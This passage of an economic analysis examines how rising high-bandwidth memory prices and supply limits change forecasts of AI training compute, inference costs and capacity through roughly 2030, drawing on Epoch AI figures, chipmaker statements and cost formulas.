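The starting cost of $1.5 billion looks reasonable. The $40,000 accelerator in the earlier example performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar over its life, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ if the rest of the system adds 50% to the price. At the lower rate, $1.5 billion buys 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is five times the compute of xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. A fivefold increase is about one year of growth at the pace since 2020.

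The growth rate of 2.5-fold a year is harder to defend, because Matsuoka gives no source for it and it is half the historical pace. But if compute kept growing 5-fold a year, the 2030 run would cost about $300 billion with normal memory prices and $615 billion in a shortage. Growth has to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy first, so 2.5-fold may be a fair average for the late 2020s even if it is too low for 2026 and 2027.

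The 10% rate is the weakest input because it doesn't fit the chip prices elsewhere in the paper. Matsuoka assumes that an accelerator bought in 2029 costs $64,000 if memory prices have returned to normal and $86,000 if they haven't, which is 34% more. But in the training projection, the shortage makes training cost 73% more by the same year. The chip is equally fast and electricity costs the same in both cases, so training should cost at most 34% more. If the difference were still 34% in 2030, the run would cost about $25 billion in a shortage instead of $38 billion.

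Matsuoka built the model with help from Anthropic's Claude and presents it as something to adjust, not as a precise forecast. The $38 billion figure is best read as a pessimistic case.

Expensive memory matters much less to companies that match last year's best models. Matsuoka estimates that matching the previous frontier by further training a freely available model costs $40 million in 2026 and will cost about $5 million in 2030. Most of that fall comes from better methods. A company with a $5 million training bill can afford to pay twice as much for hardware.

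### How many months does that cost?

A company that budgets $18.5 billion for its 2030 run gets about 10²⁹ FLOP if memory prices return to normal. In Matsuoka's shortage case the same money buys 2.07 times less, or about 5 × 10²⁸. To turn this into time, divide the logarithm of the cost ratio by the logarithm of the yearly growth in compute:

delay in years = ln(cost ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

With a ratio of 2.07 and 2.5-fold growth, the delay is 0.73 ÷ 0.92 = 0.8 years, or nine to ten months. The 2030 run therefore has as much compute as a run in early 2029 would have had without the shortage.

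Catching up takes slightly longer, because compute grows only 2.1-fold a year if the shortage and the budget plan both continue after 2030. The company then needs a full year to reach the size of training run it had planned.

The delay is shorter when compute is growing quickly, because it then takes fewer months of growth to make up a given loss. The table varies both inputs. Its last row assumes a 19% rise in accelerator prices, which is what would happen if chip designers passed on, dollar for dollar, the HBM price increase that TrendForce forecasts for 2027.

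| Assumption about hardware costs | Cost ratio in 2030 | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay if it grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per operation stops falling | 3.16 | 15 months | 9 months |
| Matsuoka's shortage rate until 2030 | 2.07 | 10 months | 5 months |
| Shortage rate for two years, then normal | 1.44 | 5 months | 3 months |
| Matsuoka's 2029 chip prices | 1.34 | 4 months | 2 months |
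| One-off 19% rise in accelerator prices | 1.19 | 2 months | 1 month |

In 2026, renters came close to the gloomy case in the first row. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an accelerator rose by about 30% between the start of that year and May. A new generation that delivers 33% more computing per dollar barely offsets that increase. The article attributes the increase to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI, not to memory costs. Four such years in a row seem unlikely.

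The two-year row assumes that hardware prices never return to their earlier path. If memory prices returned to theirs, accelerator prices could too, and the delay would disappear.

Companies also train on hardware they already have. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip's release. A company that bought accelerators in 2025 can use them in 2027 without paying 2027 memory prices, so higher prices affect training gradually.

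For these reasons, two to five months is a better central estimate than ten months. An error of that size is small in a forecast that runs to 2040, but it matters when predicting the quarter in which something will happen.

### How HBM limits the number of accelerators

So far the calculation has assumed that a company with enough money can get the chips. But an accelerator's design fixes how much HBM sits beside the logic die, and nobody can sell the chip with those places empty. The industry's output therefore has a ceiling:

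accelerators per year = gigabytes of HBM produced ÷ gigabytes per accelerator

HBM became the tightest limit on AI chip production only in 2025. Early that year, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98–99% of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, but they had used only about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and the four companies' share of HBM rose to about 90% in 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to continue through 2027.

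Some of the growth in 2025 came from a one-time shift in who bought HBM. In December 2024 the United States restricted HBM sales to China, which had been a major buyer, and the four American designers took over much of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that the whole HBM market grew 1.9-fold, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. The four designers' share rose from 66% to 90%, so their purchases grew 2.65-fold, from about $12 billion to $31.5 billion. Their share can't go much above 90%, so their future growth depends almost entirely on how much HBM the memory makers produce.

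Epoch measures HBM in dollars, so estimating the ceiling requires a price per gigabyte. Epoch puts the cost of an H200's parts at $3,480. If memory is 60% of that, the chip's 141 gigabytes cost about $15 each, close to the $14 used earlier. At $14 per gigabyte, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 amounted to about 2.5 billion gigabytes.

HBM output in 2026 is less certain because the figures conflict. TrendForce's estimate of HBM's share of all DRAM bits, combined with 4% growth in DRAM shipments, implies HBM output rose by only 17%. But Counterpoint found that HBM revenue roughly doubled in the year to the third quarter. The average price of HBM seems to have changed little, which implies output also roughly doubled. The higher estimate fits the growth in accelerator sales much better.

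TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM bits to rise from 9% to 13% in 2027. If total DRAM output grows by 17%, as its revenue forecast suggests, HBM output will grow about 1.7-fold, almost the same as Dean's assumption of 1.65-fold.

| Year | HBM output, billion gigabytes | Accelerators with 288 GB | Accelerators with 1,024 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 | 9 million | 2.4 million |
| 2026 | 2.9–5.0 | 10–17 million | 2.9–4.9 million |
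| 2027 | 4.9–8.5 | 17–29 million | 4.8–8.3 million |

Each of these ceilings assumes that every chip has the same amount of memory, so the table gives two sizes. Nvidia's A100 has 80 gigabytes and its B300 has 288, and Patel and colleagues expect its Rubin Ultra to have 1,024. Even on the higher estimate of HBM output in 2027, the industry could make fewer chips that year if all of them were Rubin Ultras than it could have made in 2025 if all of them were B300s.

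A chip with more memory usually does more computing too, so operations per gigabyte of HBM matter more to a forecast than the number of chips. For 16-bit calculations, this ratio fell by about 30% from the H100 to the GB300, because speed rose about 2.5-fold and memory 3.6-fold. Even if the ratio stayed the same in 2027, the computing power sold would grow only 1.7-fold, which is about a third below a 2.5-fold trend. That shortfall equals five months of growth at the trend rate, more than the effect of a 19% price rise.

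Staying on the 2.5-fold trend would require operations per gigabyte to rise by about half in a single year. Nvidia's Rubin could provide that increase, because Nvidia announced it with the same 288 gigabytes as the B300 and more than twice the speed with 4-bit numbers. HBM does limit training compute, but designers can get more training out of each gigabyte by increasing arithmetic capacity faster than memory. The drawback is weaker performance on tasks that depend on memory, such as decode.

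High HBM prices also help raise the ceiling on AI chip production. Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK hynix. If HBM output catches up, the supply of advanced logic wafers will probably be the next limit. The four designers used only about 11% of these wafers in 2024 and 2025 and could outbid phone makers for more, but this will get harder as AI chips take a bigger share.

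### Has the growth of computing power already slowed?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6-fold, according to Epoch AI.

The total computing power of all the chips sold so far has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Epoch's count. It tripled in 2025, and in the latest year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers it grew 2.6-fold. This looks like a steady slowdown, but most of it is arithmetic. Suppose the industry adds 1 unit of computing power in 2022, six times as much in 2023, and 2.5 times as much again in every later year:

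| Year | Added during the year | Total at the end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 7 | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | 94 | 153 | 2.6-fold |

Annual additions grow at a constant rate from 2024 on, but the total's growth rate keeps falling towards 2.5-fold a year as the effect of the 2023 surge fades. That fading alone explains why the total goes from tripling to growing 2.6-fold, so a forecaster who blamed memory for the slowdown would be mistaken.

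Forecasts of training compute also need to count chips in operation, which are fewer than chips sold. By the end of 2025, designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of those were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

Memory prices can't explain the drop from 6-fold to 2.5-fold growth, because it happened well over a year before prices surged. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled from a small base in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and no supply chain could have kept up that pace for long. The supply of HBM could explain why growth hasn't risen back above 2.5-fold since 2025, when buyers wanted more chips than they could get. But that explanation depends on how much HBM was available, and it would hold even if HBM had stayed cheap.

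There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds that they aren't statistically significant and says they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, in its quarter ending in July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps produce Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second, with about 65% more chips. This doesn't show that the HBM limit has eased, because Google may have got memory that would otherwise have gone to other chip designers.

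For training, the size of a single site matters as well, since the biggest runs need many chips working closely together. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the growth in chips sold. The evidence so far suggests that memory prices have played little or no part in any slowdown in training.

### Can bigger budgets absorb the price rise?

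Budgets have grown much faster than hardware prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' expected capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, though some of that pays for leases and power contracts. Their spending has been growing by about 70% a year and at that rate would reach about $1.2 trillion in 2027.

Suppose accelerators become 19% more expensive in 2027 and the underlying technology improves at its usual 33% a year. A budget that grows by 70% then buys 1.9 times as much compute as the year before (1.7 × 1.33 ÷ 1.19), instead of the 2.3 times it would buy without the price increase. If designers instead kept their percentage margins and raised prices by 76%, the price increase would cancel out the budget increase, and compute would grow only through better technology.

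The leading AI companies have even more room in their budgets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is close to $40 billion a year, about the total cost of Matsuoka's most expensive 2030 run. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. A $1.5 billion training run is 3% of that, and a company that wanted to keep its largest run on schedule could take the extra money from experiments or serving users.

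Even in Matsuoka's shortage case, the cost of a frontier training run grows 2.25-fold a year, well below the 3.5-fold annual growth that companies have absorbed since 2020.

Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of that debt, $34.5 billion pays for Google's chips. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on most of this loan, and the largest portion of that protected debt has an interest rate of 5.75%. Investors still lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5%. If the hardware had cost 19% more, Anthropic would have needed about $6.6 billion of extra debt, which seems manageable for a company growing this fast.

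The argument works for one company but not for the whole industry. When HBM output limits the number of accelerators, a company that doubles its budget can get more chips only if other buyers get fewer. If every company doubles its budget, together they buy the same number of chips at higher prices.

Anthropic and OpenAI can increase their share of the world's AI compute for a while, since they probably used only 15–20% of the working total at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years, and after that their compute can grow little faster than the world total. If an HBM shortage limited the world total to doubling each year, they would reach 80% in two years.

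This is probably the most important way memory could affect training forecasts. A shortage of HBM might barely slow the leading companies in 2027, but it could mean they run out sooner of chips that would otherwise go to other buyers. Anyone who extends these companies' recent growth to 2030 needs to check whether the world will have made enough accelerators.

### What happens if budgets stop growing?

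The cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer gain share, total AI investment would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year. That would be possible only if AI sped up economic growth dramatically.

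If a company's budget for its largest training run stayed at $1.5 billion a year, it would have 3.2 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026 at Matsuoka's normal rate, but only 1.5 times as much at the shortage rate. Compute grows more slowly on a flat budget, so the shortage rate would delay it by two and a half years instead of ten months.

But the combination is unlikely to last. If AI companies stopped increasing their budgets, demand for memory would weaken just as new fabs opened, and prices would probably fall. Matsuoka puts the chance of a crash in AI demand at 25% and expects a memory glut to follow it. Total computing power would keep rising for a few years even if spending stayed flat, because each year's chips add to those already installed. In the example with 153 units at the end of 2026, adding another 94 in 2027 would increase the total by 61%.

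Cheap memory wouldn't make up for the lost spending, though. Matsuoka's 2030 run uses 39 times the compute of the 2026 run if budgets grow, but 3.2 times if they stay flat, even at normal memory prices. Spending therefore changes training compute in 2030 by a factor of twelve, while the price of memory changes it by a factor of two at most.

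## How does dearer memory change forecasts of inference cost and capacity?

A steep rise in HBM prices could raise the cost of running a model on a new accelerator by 8–54%, depending on how much chip designers raise their prices. Better models and software have often cut the price of a given level of AI performance by more than that within a few months. Customers' bills can still go up because agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Capacity has kept growing through the shortage, and the world's ability to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

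### Why memory bandwidth limits decode

For every token it generates, an accelerator reads the active weights (those the model uses for that token) and the conversation's KV cache from HBM. It does only about one multiplication and one addition with each weight. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, an online essay, gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights running on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds. The chips' arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

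Servers reduce this waste by batching, which means generating a token for each of many users at once. The accelerators then read each weight once for the whole batch. But every conversation has its own KV cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data they have to read.

GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 that anyone can download, has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them for any one token, according to Matsuoka. If each weight takes up one byte and each user has a long conversation with a 20-gigabyte KV cache, a server with one user reads 60 gigabytes per token. With 100 users, the tokens need different weights, so to generate one token for each user the server reads nearly all 744 gigabytes of weights plus 2,000 gigabytes of cache, or about 27 gigabytes per token. If each cache were 1 gigabyte, the server would read 8.4 gigabytes per token.

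Accelerators have also become less suited to decode. Ma and Patterson note that Nvidia's chips got 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Arithmetic on the shorter numbers that AI models use sped up even more.

### What does it cost to read a petabyte?

Because decode consists mostly of reading memory, Matsuoka measures its cost in dollars per petabyte read from HBM. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The formula divides an accelerator's hourly cost by the number of petabytes it reads in an hour:

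cost per petabyte = (*P* · *k* ÷ (8,760 · *T*) + *W* · *U* · *e* + *o*) ÷ (3.6 · *B* · *η*)

| Symbol | Meaning | H100, paid off | New GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | Accelerator's price | – | $55,000 |
| *k* | Multiplier for the rest of the system | – | 1.5 |
| *T* | Years in service | – | 4 |
| *W* | Power draw in kilowatts | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| *U* | Multiplier for cooling and other site power | 1.3 | 1.3 |
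| *e* | Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| *o* | Operating costs per hour | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| *B* | Peak bandwidth in terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 |
| *η* | Fraction of that bandwidth achieved | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The GB300's price is the one implied by Matsuoka's result of $0.174 per petabyte. For an H100 whose owner has already paid for it, the first term disappears:

H100: ($0.07 + $0.25) ÷ 6.03 ≈ $0.054 per petabyte

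GB300: ($2.35 + $0.15 + $0.25) ÷ 15.84 ≈ $0.174 per petabyte

If the GB300's 288 gigabytes of HBM cost $32 per gigabyte instead of $14, the memory would cost about $5,200 more. If Nvidia added only that amount to the chip's price, a petabyte would cost 8% more. A petabyte would cost 54% more if Nvidia raised the chip's price by 63%, as it would if HBM doubled in price and Nvidia kept its percentage margin. The cost per petabyte rises less than the chip's price because electricity and operating costs don't change.

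| Accelerator | Price | Cost per petabyte | Compared with the paid-off H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, paid off | – | $0.054 | 1 |
| GB300 | $55,000 | $0.174 | 3.2 |
| GB300, HBM at $32 per gigabyte | $60,200 | $0.188 | 3.5 |
| GB300, price up 63% | $89,700 | $0.267 | 5.0 |

In the example with 100 long conversations, generating a million tokens requires reading about 27 petabytes and costs $4.80 on the GB300 at its original price, or $7.30 at the highest price. With 1-gigabyte caches, a million tokens cost $1.50 at the original price. Longer conversations can therefore raise the cost per token much more than expensive memory does.

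How busy the hardware is matters even more. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on utilisation and how often requests arrived.

The next generation of chips could more than offset the price rise. Matsuoka's figures imply that moving a petabyte of data through memory would cost about $0.10 on Nvidia's Rubin in 2027, about 40% less than on the GB300, because Rubin has at least twice the bandwidth. Even if Rubin cost 63% more than Matsuoka assumes, the figure would be about $0.16. Matsuoka assumed a bandwidth of 16 terabytes per second, but NVIDIA (2026) gives 19.2, which would lower the cost per petabyte further.

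### Do owners of older hardware keep their advantage?

Matsuoka argues that companies with older accelerators will keep a cost advantage over newcomers for years. A newcomer's cost per petabyte is 3.2 times an incumbent's in 2026 and 1.9 times in 2027. It then rises to about 3 times if HBM prices return to normal in 2028, or to more than 4 times if the shortage lasts until 2030.

The gap widens again as companies pay off newer chips too. By 2029, companies that bought Nvidia's B200 will be able to read a petabyte for $0.022, while a newcomer will pay $0.072 even if memory prices are normal. An established company could profitably charge a price between the two, at which a newcomer would lose money.

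But most of this advantage comes from having already paid for the chips, not from having bought memory cheaply. At Epoch AI's price of $26,000, a new H100 cost about $0.24 per petabyte by the same formula, more than a new GB300 does now. Once the GB300 is paid off, it will cost $0.025 per petabyte. If the GB300 cost $42,000, as Epoch AI estimates, instead of $55,000, the gap in 2026 would still be 2.6-fold.

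Older chips also have less memory. GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes for its weights alone, which takes ten H100s but only three GB300s. Splitting a model across more chips slows it down because the chips have to communicate more. Matsuoka therefore expects paid-off H100s to be most competitive for models that need up to 100–200 gigabytes.

Power is another constraint. Rubin provides about 2.2 times as much bandwidth per watt as the H100, so a site that can't get more electricity can still increase its bandwidth by replacing old chips. Matsuoka calculates that replacing H100s with Rubins bought at normal memory prices is worthwhile when customers pay more than about $0.11 per petabyte. Expensive memory delays that replacement.

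The formula also leaves out improvements in arithmetic and software. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* reports that, on MiniMax-M2.5, a B200 delivered 4.0 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at 22 tokens per second per user, and 8.2 times as much at 110. If those figures include the full cost of both chips, paying off the H100 would cut its hourly cost by a factor of about 4.4. It would then be slightly cheaper per token than a new B200 at the slower speed, but nearly twice as expensive at the faster one.

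Hardware bought before the surge is also quickly becoming a small part of the world's AI computing power. If that computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips less than a year old provide 62% of it. Forecasters therefore can't assume that cheap old chips will hold down average inference costs for long. The owners of those chips may not pass on the savings either, since they can rent them out at the market price in a shortage.

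### How could capacity grow 4.6-fold during a shortage?

The 4.6-fold figure for inference capacity comes from Epoch AI's inference index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Raw 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the same year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

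Memory bandwidth has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year (90% confidence interval 4.0 to 4.5), reaching 70 million terabytes per second. Some of those chips are not yet installed or are no longer in use, so working bandwidth is lower.

These figures are compatible with an HBM shortage, because supply can grow very fast and still fall short of demand. HBM output probably grew a lot in 2026, and AI chips were already using more than 90% of it in 2025. The chips also improved. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 accelerators closely enough to share a large model, which helps inference but doesn't increase the count of operations.

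If capacity grows from 100 units to 460 while demand grows from 100 to 600, customers can't get all they want and prices rise, even though capacity has more than quadrupled. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

In the same article, Sevilla expects scarcity to make access to the best models more expensive and to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. Those users may not have worse AI than they do now, since small models are improving fast enough to soon match today's best. A capacity forecast should therefore distinguish the best models from those good enough for everyday use.

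A shortage of HBM capacity may limit bandwidth less, because newer accelerators can get more bandwidth from each gigabyte. By NVIDIA's figures, Rubin gets 2.4 times as much bandwidth as the GB300 from the same amount of HBM. If HBM output grew 1.7-fold in 2027 and chip designers used all of it in accelerators with the same improvement, the total bandwidth sold would grow about fourfold. Actual growth will probably be slower, because designers will still sell some older chips and other companies' chips may improve less.

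Rubin can't explain much of the 4.6-fold growth already measured, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of it by July 2026. Rubin makes another year of rapid growth plausible, but a forecaster shouldn't assume 4.6-fold growth every year, because each generation of chips brings a one-off improvement.

### How does a price rise compare with other progress?

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, it takes about ten weeks to offset a 63% rise in hardware costs:

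ln(1.63) ÷ ln(13) = 0.19 years

The estimate tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. One of them, GPQA Diamond, tests physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

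Roodman and Bye found that the price falls fastest when a score is new, dropping by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that AI companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Some of the thirteenfold fall therefore probably comes from shrinking profits rather than lower costs.

The fall in the price of a given score already partly reflects cheaper hardware, so treating the price trend and hardware costs as independent would count hardware twice. If computing per dollar normally improves 1.4-fold a year, everything else lowers the price about 9.3-fold. In a year when hardware stopped improving and became 63% more expensive, the price would still fall nearly sixfold (9.3 ÷ 1.63), which is much slower than the trend but still fast.

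Other researchers have found slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimates that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year, while the price of the same model fell by only about 10%.

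| What the price measures | Annual fall | Time to offset a 63% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman) | 13-fold | 10 weeks |
| The same, two years after a model first reached the score (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 16 weeks |
| A given benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 11–16 weeks |
| Better algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3-fold | 5 months |
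| Market prices adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 8 months |
| The same model over time (Zhu) | 1.1-fold | Nearly 5 years |

The gap between ten weeks and five years comes mostly from how customers behave. Roodman's rate applies to a customer who switches whenever a cheaper adequate model comes out. A company that has tested one model thoroughly and doesn't want to replace it gets little of that saving, so higher hardware costs could affect it for years.

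All of these are prices, which can fall while costs rise. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to make large losses, so the falling prices may partly reflect subsidies. If the companies had to start making a profit just as their hardware got more expensive, prices could rise by more than the added cost of the memory.

Zhu also found that excluding benchmarks flagged because their questions may have leaked into the training data changed the annual rate by about two-thirds of the main estimate. The thirteenfold rate is therefore best treated as applying to one kind of customer on one set of tests. The best available estimates still suggest that progress in models and software will outweigh the rise in memory prices for anyone willing to switch models.

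### Why can a user's bill still rise?

Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

Agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data from the AI marketplace OpenRouter cited in Nvidia's article *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). If a customer replaces a chat request with an agent and the price per token halves, the bill is still 7.5 times as high. The customer may get much more for the money, though, since the agent might fix a bug that the chatbot could only describe.

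Much of an agent's token use comes from processing the same context repeatedly. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens of files, test results and reasoning, the conversation ends at 100,000 tokens. But if the model processes the whole conversation at every step, it receives 2.55 million input tokens in total, about 96% of which are repeats.

Storing the KV cache saves the server from recomputing repeated tokens. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents, at least 95% of input tokens are already in the cache. But the cache takes up memory between steps, and the accelerator has to read it again for every new token. Quilici and colleagues say that agents with long contexts now make up most inference traffic, so the typical token needs more memory than it did when chatbots dominated.

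A forecaster of total inference cost should separately estimate the number of tasks, the tokens per task and the cost per token. More expensive memory directly raises only the cost per token, but customers may respond by giving agents fewer tasks or shorter contexts, which would reduce the number of tokens they use.

### Which ways of using less HBM have measured savings?

The most immediate option is to store weights and KV caches with fewer bits. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses 4 bits per value, plus an 8-bit scaling factor for each group of 16 values. That averages 4.5 bits per value, so a model needs less than a third of the space it would at 16 bits. If the 20-gigabyte caches in the earlier example used 16 bits per value, NVFP4 would shrink each one to 5.6 gigabytes. The server would then read 13 gigabytes per token instead of 27, and the savings would exceed the cost added by even the highest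 GB300 price.

Tests show large savings from NVFP4, but not all of them come from using less memory. SemiAnalysis reports that running Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 on a B200 with NVFP4 cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.7 compared with another 4-bit format. Both formats need roughly the same memory for the weights, so most of that saving probably comes from faster arithmetic.

Compression also has a limit. Matsuoka thinks the best methods for compressing KV caches get close to the theoretical minimum size, and assumes that bytes read per token will fall by 30% a year. That alone would offset a 43% rise in the cost of a petabyte, but a slower decline of 15% a year would offset only an 18% rise.

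Sparse models, such as GLM-5.2, use only some of their weights for each token. This greatly reduces arithmetic and, with few users, also reduces how many weights the server reads from memory. But the server still has to keep all the weights in memory, and with 100 users it reads nearly all of them. Ma and Patterson therefore list sparsity among the trends that make inference need more memory. According to Matsuoka, GLM-5.2 costs about a sixth as much to use as comparable proprietary models, but prices include profit, so the difference doesn't measure any saving in HBM.

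Moving idle caches to ordinary DRAM also frees HBM. In Nvidia's new racks, the connection between the processor's DRAM and the accelerator carries 1.8 terabytes per second, so a 20-gigabyte cache could return to HBM in about 11 milliseconds.

Moving a cache from HBM to DRAM frees the accelerator to serve another user, but at 2026 prices it doesn't save money on the memory itself. Twenty gigabytes cost about $280 in HBM at $14 per gigabyte and about $300 in DRAM at Counterpoint's average price. If HBM reaches $32 per gigabyte, DRAM will cost about half as much. NVIDIA also describes a storage system that lets many servers share caches kept on SSDs.

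NVIDIA reports that these methods and its new hardware together give Rubin racks up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on the AgentX benchmark. Koparkar says token costs fall 35-fold. These are the manufacturer's own measurements, and the 30-fold figure applies when each user gets 160 tokens per second. The older racks may do especially badly at that speed. Memory bandwidth per accelerator rose only 2.4-fold, so a forecaster shouldn't apply a 30-fold gain to all inference.

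Ma and Patterson propose more radical hardware changes. One is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM. By their rough estimates, a stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM4 stack, and both could deliver about 1.6 terabytes per second. But flash wears out if written to too often, and each read takes microseconds to start. It therefore suits weights, which don't change during inference, better than KV caches.

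High-bandwidth flash would reduce the number of memory stacks needed to hold a model, but not the number needed to read it quickly. GLM-5.2's weights would fit in two flash stacks instead of 16 HBM4 stacks, but reading all the weights would take about 0.23 seconds instead of 0.03. A company that needed fast answers would still have to buy many stacks. The design seems most useful for very large sparse models and for large collections of documents that seldom change.

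Two of their other proposals put processors closer to the memory. Adding processors to the bottom die of an HBM stack would cut power use by a factor of two to three, but bandwidth would stay the same, so it wouldn't reduce the amount of HBM needed. A custom design with the memory stacked directly on the processor could provide more bandwidth per gigabyte, but would be harder to cool. A third proposal, faster connections between chips, would make large models respond more quickly.

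Avoiding HBM has proved difficult. Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied on SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself, but language models soon became too large for it and both companies had to add external DRAM. A forecast for 2027 can reasonably include savings from 4-bit formats and better use of caches, since companies can already buy hardware that supports them. It shouldn't rely on high-bandwidth flash or custom stacking, which Ma and Patterson present as research directions.

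## How long will memory stay expensive?

DRAM prices will probably stay high through 2027 and start falling in 2028, but they may not return to their old level until the 2030s. Forecasters disagree mostly about what happens after 2027, and their views fall into three groups.

Some expect a normal cycle, in which high profits pay for new factories and prices fall once those factories start producing. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and has warned that memory booms have always ended at that point (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). TrendForce's central scenario, in which prices fall from early 2028, fits this view.

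Others expect the shortage to last. Samsung expects supply to remain tight in 2028, and SK hynix expects a shortage until 2030. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, says the company has no "line of sight" to a balanced market, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

A third possibility is that AI companies cut their spending and the shortage turns into a glut. Matsuoka gives this outcome a 25% chance.

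### How much of 2027 and 2028 have the makers already sold?

SK hynix told analysts in October 2026 that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, as 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. But its signed agreements, with 14 customers, cover only a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The claim also counts demand that the company is still negotiating, according to 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*. SK hynix also said it would adjust its use of the remaining capacity as the market changes, which it couldn't do if it had already sold everything.

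| Maker | Already committed | Long-term agreements |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | 14 customers |
| Samsung | All HBM for 2027 | 10 customers, with 10 more negotiating |
| Micron | Over 75% of output in 2027 | 26 agreements, over 35% of revenue through 2030 |

The Samsung figures come from 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Micron's 75% comes from 华尔街见闻's transcript of Micron's September call, where the company also said most of its negotiations were now about 2028. So the makers have sold most of their 2027 supply, but much of their 2028 supply is still unsold.

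SK hynix's statement that customers want more than twice what it can supply may overstate how much memory they need, because buyers who expect a shortage can inflate their orders. A company that needs 100 units might ask each of the three big makers for 67, expecting to get only half, and the makers would together count 201 units of demand. Buyers did this during the pandemic, and the extra orders disappeared when supply improved.

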